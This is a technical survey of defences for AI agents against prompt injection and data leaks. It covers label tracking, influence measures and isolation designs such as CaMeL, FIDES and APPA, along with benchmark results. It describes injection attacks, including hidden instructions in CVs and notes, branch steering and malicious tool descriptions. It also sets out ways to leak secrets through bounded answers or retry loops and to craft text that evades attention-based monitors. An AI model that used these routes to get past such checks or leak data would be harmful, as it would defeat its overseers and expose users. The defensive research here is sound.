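In a system that tracks information flow, a false label at the source would be hard to detect later. If someone marks a secret file as public to get it past a check, the propagation rule will treat everything made from it as public too.

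### Work that moves elsewhere

Three participants in the same interview study used AI on personal laptops instead of their company computers. Security specialists call the use of AI outside an organisation's approved systems "shadow AI". It can involve deliberately getting around a block. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that Gloucestershire Police dismissed a staff member who had used AI against the force's rules and reached blocked sites through personal accounts.

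Estimates of how common this is vary widely. The largest survey, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites the survey's finding that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. The survey also found that 70% used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided, and that 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI.

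Deloitte's 2026 survey of 25,000 people in the UK found a much lower figure. Almost one in ten workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. The questions aren't equivalent, because someone can break a policy with an approved tool, for example by giving it confidential data. Claims Journal also mentions a Microsoft report that put unauthorised use at 71%, but Microsoft sells AI tools to employers.

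None of these figures shows that strict rules caused the behaviour. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* reports that 60% of 2,900 full-time UK workers either said their employer had no AI guidelines or were unsure whether it had any. Some of them may use whatever is convenient because nobody has told them what is allowed. A ban can also come after the harm. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

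The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises in *Shadow IT* that organisations should refine their policies if employees need insecure workarounds to "get the job done". It also advises against blaming those employees, because their colleagues would then hide their own workarounds. For AI, ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that the NCSC recommends finding out why people use unapproved tools and offering secure alternatives. An NCSC official told Claims Journal that organisations could not hope to block every AI tool.

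### Why a workaround can be reasonable

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sound economic decision. One example was the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. Checking for a minute a day takes each user about six hours a year. Herley estimated that across all users, this time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the money lost to phishing. Everyone who follows the advice spends this time, but only the few who would have been victims benefit.

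The calculation changes if most of the loss would fall on others. Suppose a developer spends ten seconds on each of 50 permission prompts a day. That takes about 35 hours over 250 working days. If careful answers prevent a 1% yearly chance of losing 40 hours of the developer's own work, they save the developer an average of 0.4 hours a year, and the developer would do better to switch the prompts off. But if the company would lose 10,000 hours in the same accident, the prompts save it an average of 100 hours a year, and it should want the developer to keep reading them.

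For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies. They found that employees weighed the effort of following a security rule against the benefits to themselves and to the organisation. They proposed that an employee will put only a limited amount of effort into security, and that each demand uses up some of it. Once this budget is used up, the employee is much more likely to look for a way around the next rule.

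On this view, a false positive in one control can weaken another. A nurse who has logged in 40 times today may have less patience for a barcode that won't scan. The budget is a metaphor, though, and 17 interviews cannot show how large it is or how quickly it recovers.

### How coverage affects protection

A simple calculation shows how a stricter control can give less protection:

```
protection = detection rate × share of work still covered
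```

Suppose a strict control catches 99% of harmful actions, but people switch it off for 25% of their work. A looser control catches 89%, and people switch it off for only 5%.

```
strict control: 0.99 × 0.75 = 74%
looser control: 0.89 × 0.95 = 85%
```

The strict control does better only if people switch it off for less than about 14.6% of their work.

The 89% is auto mode's result in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, and the 25% matches the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. The other two numbers are hypothetical. Permission prompts were much less effective than the strict control in this example, since the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If users caught the same share and switched the prompts off for 25% of their work, the prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous commands.

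The formula assumes that harmful actions are equally common in covered and uncovered work. If people bypass the strict control only for throwaway projects, the uncovered 25% of their work might contain 5% of the harmful actions, and the control would stop 94% of the total. If they bypass it when they are rushing to repair a live system, that 25% might contain half the harmful actions, and the control would stop about 50%.

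It also assumes that nothing else protects the uncovered work. If a sandbox stops 60% of the harmful actions there, the total stopped is about 89% with the strict control and 88% with the looser one. A strict control that people sometimes bypass is therefore easier to justify if there is a good second defence.

The formula counts all harmful actions equally. The strict control could be the better choice if the extra actions it catches are the most damaging. The formula also doesn't account for attackers who deliberately target work the control doesn't cover.

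To choose between two such controls, a designer would need to know how quickly coverage falls as false positives increase, but none of the cases above measures this. Vista's prompts became less frequent, for example, but Microsoft's published figures do not show whether fewer people then switched them off.

### Warnings people heed and controls that last

Strict warnings do not always drive people to ignore them. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed over 25 million security warnings in the browsers Firefox and Chrome. They measured how often users clicked through to the website anyway:

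| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which appear when a site is on a list of known dangerous sites. A certificate error means the browser cannot verify a site's identity, often because the site's owner made a mistake. Herley had argued that practically all such errors were false alarms. The higher click-through rates for certificate errors fit the idea that people discount unreliable warnings, but the large gap between the two browsers shows that reliability is not the only factor.

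Design can explain some of the difference. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) tested a new certificate warning for Chrome that made the safe choice much more prominent. Nearly 30% more of all users turned back, although the new text did not get most people to understand the threat. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder et al., 2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had obeyed or ignored a real warning. It reported many different reasons and no single dominant problem such as habituation.

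Browser warnings are relatively easy to heed because most people see them rarely and can often find what they want on another site. A developer may face dozens of prompts in an afternoon and still has to finish the task.

Some controls have lasted even though users cannot skip them. Google has enforced SELinux throughout Android since version 5.0 in 2014, and ordinary users have no setting to turn it off. Fedora's developers disabled the same technology, but their strict policy had to work on computers that owners had set up in many different ways. Phone makers know what system software each model will run and can test the policy against it.

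Websites can also use HTTP Strict Transport Security, a 2012 standard, to stop browsers from letting users bypass certificate errors. A site that makes a mistake with its certificate then loses its visitors until it fixes the mistake, so much of the harm from the false positive falls on the organisation that can correct it.

Making a control mandatory prevents people from switching it off or granting themselves exceptions, but they can still enter false information or work elsewhere. The clinicians who ordered unneeded blood thinners could not skip the order, and the police employee in Gloucestershire reached blocked sites through personal accounts. People are less likely to work around a mandatory control if it seldom blocks legitimate work, or if they have a quick, approved way to continue when it does.

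## Tracking more precisely what influenced a model's output

Attaching fewer unnecessary labels is one way to reduce how often a control blocks harmless work. Under permissive propagation, an agent's summary gets only the labels of the documents that influenced it, rather than those of every document the agent opened.

It is difficult to establish which inputs influenced a model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* outlines two approaches. One estimates how much information an output carries about each input, and the other removes or alters inputs to see how the agent's actions change. Neither is standard yet. Costa and colleagues' framework allows permissive propagation, but they did not use it, and Kim and colleagues still join the labels of every input that may have influenced a result.

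### Two definitions of influence

One definition of influence is visible use, meaning that the output copies, translates or summarises an input, or that the input determined a decision, a calculated value or the format. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition because a decision based on an input should carry that input's label. Under the other definition, an input influenced the output if removing it and running the model again changes the output.

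The definitions give different results when the same content occurs twice. Suppose two confidential memos both give 4 March as a launch date, and a user asks an agent for the date. The answer uses the memos, but if the system removes either one, the model still finds the date in the other and gives the same answer. The system would detect the dependence only by removing both memos together. If it tested them one at a time, it would conclude that neither influenced the answer and label a confidential date public.

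Checking for visible use of a source can also keep a label unnecessarily. If a public press release and a confidential memo contain the same information, an answer using that information will match both. A tracker might then keep the memo's label, even though the model could have given the same answer from the press release alone.

Xu and colleagues tested, on four models, how duplicated content affects methods for identifying the source of an answer. They measured how often a method ranked the real source above an unrelated passage, where guessing would score 50%. Removing one passage at a time scored 92.9% to 96.6% when the content occurred once, but 54.0% to 68.8% after they inserted two more copies.

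Some methods alter an input slightly instead of removing it. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) nudges the numerical representation of a passage and estimates, in bits, how much an observer could learn about the nudge from the model's output. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the model's recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text. A computer-checked proof shows that, under mild assumptions about the model, the measure is an upper bound on the information that flows to the output from very small changes.

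Small changes can mislead when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a model approves a request with probability

```
1 / (1 + e^(−20u))
```

where u = 1 represents what a document currently contains and u = −1 represents the opposite. At u = 1, approval is almost certain, and a slight change in u makes almost no difference, so the measured influence is close to zero. But at u = −1 the model would almost certainly refuse. Xu and colleagues use a model of this kind to prove that near-zero sensitivity cannot rule out influence. Fenton's program exploited a similar gap.

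### Answering again from fewer inputs

A system does not need a perfect measure of influence if it is willing to generate the answer twice. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. For each less restrictive label, the system keeps only the documents that may flow to that label. It then calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer from those documents alone.
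3. If the answer remains likely enough, the system chooses that label and has the model answer again from the smaller set.
4. The system returns only the new answer, with the less restrictive label.

Step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the successive pieces of the answer probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

```
perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)
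```

The smaller set passes if it raises the perplexity of the original answer by no more than a chosen tolerance.

In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted web page gives about 8.4 million, and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million, an answer that remains likely when the untrusted page is removed. The system therefore regenerates the answer from the trusted page and labels it trusted.

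The procedure also handles the two confidential memos correctly. When the system tests the label "public", it removes both memos at once. The model is then unlikely to output the date, so the answer stays labeled confidential.

If the system wrongly judges a document unimportant, the new answer may be worse, but it cannot repeat anything from that document because the model did not receive it the second time. The label therefore remains sound for the new answer's content. A small implicit flow is still possible because the restricted documents affect which label the system chooses, so an observer might learn something from whether an answer is labeled public.

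Siddiqui and colleagues tested their system on 40 conversations with an agent, using versions of Llama 2. In 20 of them, the agent could have answered from trusted sources alone, and the system found the better label in at least 17 of those. It did less well on questions about news articles. With the smaller model, it improved the label for about 57% of the 647 questions where a better label was possible. In about 23% of the cases where it chose a less restrictive label, it left out an article that the answer needed.

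The search takes extra model calls, and in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. It stays small when there are only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted. An attacker can also add distracting text that stops the system from finding a better label, which makes the agent less useful but does not let untrusted text pass as trusted.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a screener that predicts which parts of the conversation the agent's next step depends on. In one version, a second language model reads the whole conversation and lists the relevant parts. In the other, a small neural network makes the prediction from an open model's attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier pieces of text as it produces each new one.

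RTBAS joins the labels of the parts the screener selects and blanks out everything more restricted than the joined label before the agent's model chooses its next step. As in the previous method, a mistake by the screener can leave the agent without information it needs or attach a needless label, but it cannot let the model use hidden text under a label that is too permissive.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, skipping every action that would have needed the user's approval. RTBAS stopped all attacks that violated the policy. Without attacks, it reduced task completion by 10% with the second model as screener and by 7.4% with attention. On the Slack tasks, the agent completed only 22% with the second model and 33% with attention. Many of these tasks require acting on untrusted web pages. More precise tracking can't help with those, because the page does influence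 the action.

The RTBAS researchers also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight. Asking for confirmation whenever private data was in the context caused needless requests in 11 tasks. RTBAS reduced that number to 3 with the second model and 6 with attention. In 4 tasks, both versions hid private data that the task required when they should have asked the user. Screening roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks.

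### Reconstructing influence from logs

After an agent has finished, investigators may also want to know what influenced one of its actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which builds a graph from the agent's logs. The graph connects sources, stored memories and later actions, including actions in other sessions. For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint looks for copied text and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it has a language model judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source.

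This question can reveal that an email changed what the agent did even if none of the email's words appear in the result. But the answer is a model's prediction, and NeuroTaint checks only one source at a time. If two emails gave the same malicious instruction, it could conclude that neither email influenced the agent, because the agent would have done the same thing with only one of them.

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with their own version of FIDES on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real flow:

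| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by FIDES-style tracker | Flagged by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flow | 200 | 108 | 187 |
| Source and sensitive action present, but no flow | 140 | 94 | 1 |
| Similar topic, but no flow | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Model could have supplied the content from general knowledge | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Other clean scenarios | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The FIDES-style tracker mostly checked whether a path led from a source to a sensitive action, which explains why it flagged so many of the 140 harmless controls. NeuroTaint flagged only one of those controls, but it flagged all 14 scenarios with a similar topic because it uses similar meaning as part of its evidence for a flow.

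The comparison is weak evidence against conservative tracking in general. A tracker that joined every label in the context and kept labels in memory should not have missed 92 real flows, as the FIDES-style version did. That version raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses. Cai and colleagues also state that "safe-control policies" used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If this means that the harmless controls ran under the stricter setting, NeuroTaint had an advantage it would lack in real use, where nobody knows in advance which cases are harmless.

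NeuroTaint works on completed logs, so it can help explain an incident or find a faulty rule, but it can't stop the actions recorded in them.

### Reading attention in one pass

Sightline, the tool built by Xu and colleagues, does not need to generate a new answer to determine whether to keep each input's label. It is designed for programs that insert values, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, into a prompt template. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions in the text. A computer-checked proof shows that small changes to an input cannot affect the output if the input receives no attention, either directly or through intermediate text.

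Models give some attention to every input, even those they don't use. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to recognise which patterns of attention indicate use. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier uses 3,456 measurements from a single run of the model over the recorded prompt and answer. Three large language models supplied the correct labels by reading each prompt and answer and voting on whether the answer reflected each input.

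The main test used 4,918 input-output pairs for each of four models, taken from open-source programs that were new to the classifier. The real input values were not available, so a language model generated plausible ones. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not influence the output. On ordinary calls like these, the conservative rule is right about most inputs, and even a perfect tracker would remove only about one label in eight.

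For the 20% of outputs where the models were most confident, Sightline ranked used inputs above unused ones 90.9% to 96.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% to 75.3% for the better version of GIF. It also detected all 476 cases where a model copied a planted value word for word. A run takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, whereas asking one large model about one input takes about 13 seconds and costs 4 cents. When a closed model's attention is not available, Sightline can use an open model's attention instead, with similar accuracy.

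### Choosing how many flows to miss

The classifier gives each input a score, and the system needs a threshold below which it drops the label. Sightline sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits how often a system misses true cases, however good or bad its scores are. For a target miss rate α, it works as follows:

1. Collect labelled calls from n groups of related programs, and draw one true flow from each group at random.
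2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down, and use the kth lowest score as the threshold.

With 999 groups and a target of 1%, k is 10. A new true flow drawn in the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the combined 1,000, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. With fewer than 99 groups, k is zero and the system cannot drop any labels.

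At a 1% target, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model removed 22.4% to 37.7% under the same calibration. When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline on a different collection of programs, it still removed 43.8% to 60.1% of the spurious flows and missed about 1% of true flows.

Because most inputs do reach the output, even a 1% miss rate can mean that a noticeable share of the labels removed were necessary. Suppose 870 of 1,000 inputs reach the output and 130 do not, and these rates apply evenly. Sightline would remove 57 to 85 needless labels and about 9 necessary ones, so roughly 9% to 13% of its removals would be mistakes.

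The limit also applies only on average. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B with a 5% target, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows among the most confident outputs. Calibrating each confidence level separately can prevent this imbalance, and in the main test doing so reduced the benefit only slightly.

For agents, Xu and colleagues replayed 120 AgentDojo steps in which Qwen3-8B requested a tool while under attack. With an allowed miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and missed 3.9% of true flows. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past a policy like the one in FIDES, but with so few attempts, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 8%.

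### Repeated calls and deliberate attacks

The join over the whole context never loses a true label. Sightline loses a few, and the losses can accumulate when one call's output becomes the next call's input. If each of ten calls keeps a true label with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the label survives all ten with probability

```
0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90
```

At the 3.9% miss rate in the agent test, the result would be about 0.67. Limiting misses to 1% per call does not limit them to 1% over a whole task, although real misses may not be independent, and an agent that keeps the original document in its context has more chances to reattach the label.

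The calibration also assumes that future calls resemble those in the calibration data. That may be reasonable for a company checking its own programs for accidental leaks, at least until it changes the model or the kind of work. An attacker can break the assumption by looking for wording that steers the model but produces the attention pattern of unused text. The AgentDojo attacks were not written to evade Sightline, so the test does not show how hard such wording would be to find. Trackers that follow only some of a program's branches have the same weakness.

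Siddiqui and colleagues note that other estimates of influence could replace the one in their procedure, so a designer could use Sightline to choose which inputs to leave out and then have the model answer again without them. This would combine Sightline's speed with the stronger guarantee of answering again. If Sightline missed a flow, the new answer would be worse but would not lose a label it needed. The system would need a second model call whenever it wanted a less restrictive label.

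## Isolating restricted data from the rest of an agent's work

More precise tracking removes unnecessary labels from an agent's output. Another approach keeps the strict rule but has a separate model or process read the restricted data. This keeps the data out of the agent's main context, so the label on that context does not become more restrictive.

### Secret data in a separate computation

Programming-language researchers used this idea before AI agents existed. LIO, a Haskell library described in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012), gives a running program one current label. This label rises as the program reads secret data, like the label on the analyst's floating session. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) points out that a program that has read a secret cannot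 write even the number 42 to a public channel, although 42 is unrelated to the secret.

LIO's remedy is an operation called `toLabeled`, which runs part of the program separately. Suppose a public program needs the total of a secret salary list:

1. The programmer declares that the result will be secret.
2. The sub-computation starts with the main program's label, public.
3. It reads the list, and its label rises to secret.
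4. When it finishes, LIO checks that its label is no more restrictive than the declared one.
5. LIO restores the main program's label to public and hands over the total as a sealed value labelled secret.

The main program can store the sealed total or pass it on, and can still write to public places. If LIO returned the total unsealed, the program could publish it immediately. The program's label rises only if it opens the total, so the method prevents label creep only as long as the program doesn't need to know the total.

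### Sorting a bug report

Suppose a software company lets anyone post bug reports on a public website. An employee asks an agent to read report 482 and file it in the company's internal database under the right severity and component (the part of the product it affects). The request is trusted, but the report is not, because a stranger could have hidden instructions in it. The database accepts a record only if the agent was in a trusted context when it decided to write it, though the record may contain untrusted text.

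The basic taint-tracking planner fails at this task. Reading the report makes its whole context untrusted, so it can no longer write to the database unless a person endorses the report. Four designs avoid this.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them:

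1. The privileged model asks for report 482. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the severity and component of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model answers, and the controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks to file `$VAR1` and `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the contents.

If the report contains an instruction to delete the database, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot carry it out. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

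A hidden instruction can also change the quarantined model's answer. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then takes all the right steps but sends the document to the attacker.

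CaMeL adds checks on the values themselves. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before anything reads the report:

```
report = get_report(482)
fields = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the severity and component of [report]",
    output_schema=BugFields)
add_to_database(fields, text=report)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs this program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. In Bob's case, the policy could require the user's approval for an unfamiliar address. The privileged model finishes planning before the program fetches the report, so an instruction hidden in the report cannot add steps to the plan.

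FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, calls its planner after every step, as ordinary agents do. It hides a value in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the context's label more restrictive. For report 482, the planner could see the report's number and submission date, which the website generated, but not its title or text. The planner can ask an isolated model questions about a hidden value, and the answer goes into another variable. When the planner files the report, FIDES labels the decision to call the tool as trusted and the record's contents as untrusted, whereas the plain tracker gives both the same label.

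APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, adapts LIO's sub-computations to an ordinary agent. Before the agent reads anything that would tighten its label, APPA stops it, and the agent must accept the new restrictions or find another route. One route is a temporary branch:

1. The agent specifies what the branch may return, in this case a severity and a component from fixed lists.
2. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label. If it started with a clean label, the agent could use it to remove the labels from secrets it had already read.
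3. The branch reads the report and becomes untrusted, while the main context stays trusted.
4. APPA checks the returned fields against the specification, discards the branch's conversation and passes the fields to the main agent.

The fields may be yes-or-no answers, numbers within set limits or items from fixed lists, but not free text. The main agent can therefore file the severity, the component and the report's number, but not the report's wording. Giving sensitive tools to separate agents also keeps labels separate, but APPA does not need this permanent division because it creates a branch only when a task requires one.

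Even after their format has been checked, the fields remain untrusted unless the system's operator has declared in advance that answers of this kind may count as trusted. Without that declaration, accepting them would tighten the main context's label just as reading the report would.

### When the next step depends on the report

Now suppose the company wants the agent to alert an engineer by opening an incident in the database if the bug is critical, and to add the report to a backlog otherwise. In the original task, the agent could make the same tool calls whatever the report contained, but now it has to choose between two based on the report's contents.

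Costa and colleagues call the original kind of task data independent and the new kind data dependent. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data d₁, d₂ and so on:

```
S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅
```

Complete isolation works only for tasks whose steps don't depend on the data, because a planner with no information about the report cannot choose what to do with it. Each of the four designs therefore allows the report some limited influence.

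In the Dual LLM pattern, the controller may pass the report's category to the privileged model after checking that it is on a fixed list. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes both options into the plan, and the interpreter picks one once it has the severity. FIDES can reveal a yes-or-no answer to its planner and record the answer's format in its label. Formats form a lattice, in which a yes-or-no answer can carry less information than an item from a longer list, and a list item less than free text. A policy can then allow the agent to open an incident after receiving an untrusted yes or no, but not after receiving untrusted free text.

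This table shows the label on the main model's context at each stage:

| Design | Request arrives | Report fetched | Severity extracted | Agent chooses between incident and backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tracking | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted, so the database refuses the record |
| Dual LLM | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Treated as trusted once the controller has checked the category |
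| CaMeL | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, because the interpreter makes the choice |
| FIDES | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted, but limited to a yes or no |
| APPA | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted until the branch returns | Trusted if the company has approved such answers, otherwise untrusted |

CaMeL's context stays trusted, but a strict policy could still block the incident, because the interpreter can apply the severity's label to any tool call that depends on the severity.

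None of these designs works well if the report itself sets out the steps the agent must follow. Suppose the employee asks the agent to follow the reporter's instructions for reproducing the bug. The planner cannot list every possible step in advance, and the isolated model cannot convey the steps in a yes-or-no answer. If the planner reads the instructions, its context is correctly labeled untrusted, because a stranger would then be choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES.

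Even choices that a planner can foresee may require very long plans. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking, so nearly every step depends on what appears there. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that went unused in a given run. The isolated agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models without isolation.

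### FIDES against the plain tracker

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the plain tracker on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o for both and enforcing the policies. There were no attacks in these runs:

| Setting | Share of tasks that are data dependent | Completed by plain tracker | Completed by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
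| Slack messages | 42.9% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average rose from about 42% to 50%. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies had blocked little and GPT-4o often misused the variables.

Much of the remaining loss came from the model rather than the policies. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES still completed about 24 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. With o1, a model that reasons before answering, the gap shrank to 6 points. FIDES with o1 completed 68% of travel tasks with the checks on, and it beat the plain tracker by 16 points on average. Both models tested date from 2024, so current ones may handle variables better.

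Hiding the data did not guarantee security by itself. Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent, because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables. With the checks on, none succeeded. The evaluation left out the mechanism that forces answers into a fixed format, since most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well FIDES would choose between an incident and the backlog.

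Isolation helps less when the policy also requires actions to use trusted values. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested an agent that writes its whole plan in advance and never shows tool results to the planner. Turning on its label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed untrusted results to actions requiring trusted ones. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed about half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

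### How well APPA recovers from blocks

Branches are one of several remedies in APPA. When APPA blocks a tool call, it gives the agent a list of approved remedies that could allow the call. The agent might have to complete a missing step (such as logging a legal check), pass the data through an approved program that removes personal details, or get permission for that one call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if any combination of the registered remedies would clear the block, a search will find it.

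They tested APPA with three models on two sets of tasks. AgentThreatBench contains 24 existing tests of attacks on agents, and Bench-Corp contains 20 office tasks that they wrote themselves. Half of the runs used a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in the data. The ranges below cover all three models and both prompts:

| | AgentThreatBench | Bench-Corp |
|---|---|---|
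| Tasks completed with APPA | 64.2–76.7% | 87–91% |
| Successful attacks with APPA | 0 of 720 runs | 0 of 600 runs |
| Tasks completed by an unguarded agent | 83.3–97.5% | 88–93% |
| Runs with a successful attack on an unguarded agent | 11.7–66.7% | 30–38% |

On Bench-Corp, APPA prevented every attack, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without it. But Kravchenko and colleagues designed those tasks to exercise APPA's mechanisms, so ordinary office work might go less smoothly. Task completion fell more on AgentThreatBench, although part of the drop came from the scoring. In three memory tasks, APPA failed mostly because its correct answers lacked the exact phrase the scorer required.

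If the 1,320 protected runs were independent, zero successful attacks would put the true attack rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But the runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

Suggested remedies made a large difference in a further test on Bench-Corp. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% with the remedies and the tool for carrying them out removed. No attacks succeeded in any version. An agent that knows only that its action is forbidden often cannot find an acceptable alternative, which fits the repeated attempts that Kolluri and colleagues saw in their failed runs. The result covers one model on one set of tasks, and the full system was run earlier than the other versions.

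Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two configurations of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and let attacks through in 26% to 35% of runs. These results are not a fair measure of FIDES as a design, because its policies in this test omitted several rules that Bench-Corp scores, such as sending a message only once or completing steps in a required order. On AgentThreatBench, one FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash (72.5% against 64.2% with the standard prompt), because its policy did not check what the agent told users from memory.

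### False answers and small leaks

A fixed format limits what an untrusted report can make an agent do, but the answer can still be false. A malicious report could cause the isolated model to give a false rating in the correct format. If it rated a serious security flaw as minor, the flaw would sit in the backlog, and if it rated a trivial bug as critical, it could wake an engineer at night. A company should therefore approve a set of answers only if it could tolerate an attacker choosing among them. That risk may be acceptable for sorting bugs, since someone can correct the rating later, but not for deciding whether to issue a large refund.

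Foerster and colleagues call one version of this attack branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that an agent looking for a cookie notice to dismiss would click the advertisement and land on the attacker's website. The agent still followed its plan, which included dismissing cookie notices.

Fixed formats also limit leaks of confidential data but don't prevent them. Suppose a branch reads a secret file and returns one of 4 severities, one of 16 components and a ticket number up to a million. These fields allow 64 million combinations, or about 26 bits, so a compromised branch could leak a 128-bit encryption key in five answers. The main agent already knows the ticket number, so the branch could leave it out, which would cut the capacity to 6 bits. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the whole key if the agent asks 128 questions. The company therefore has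 to limit the total number of answers as well as the size of each one.

Like the monitors that Fenton's program defeats, CaMeL does not raise a variable's label on a branch that the program skips, so the variable can reveal one bit of a secret. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL also runs inside an ordinary retry loop that it does not track. An attacker could use repeated attempts to extract the entire secret one bit at a time.

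LIO prevents the leak through skipped branches by raising its current label as soon as the program reads the secret. LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' language for agents, likewise stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation because of a secret. Both methods prevent the leak by blocking more programs. FIDES does not prevent this leak because it tracks only direct flows.

### Misplaced trust

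Isolation also depends on correct labels and software. If the company labels its public bug reports as trusted, FIDES will show them to the planner. APPA relies on each tool's description of what it reads and changes, and on the programs that check formats or remove personal details. APPA can discard a branch's conversation, but it cannot undo actions the branch has already taken, such as sending an email. FLOWSH, by contrast, can discard a command's file changes.

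Tool descriptions can carry an attack. Costa and colleagues assume that they are trustworthy, but Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) showed in *ACE* that a malicious app's description could manipulate the planner of an earlier isolation system. Their system, ACE, first plans from the user's request alone, using imaginary tools, and then matches those tools to the installed apps. This keeps the descriptions out of the first stage of planning, but the matching can fail. Girrens and Wang tried the same method and found that such failures were the main limit on its usefulness.

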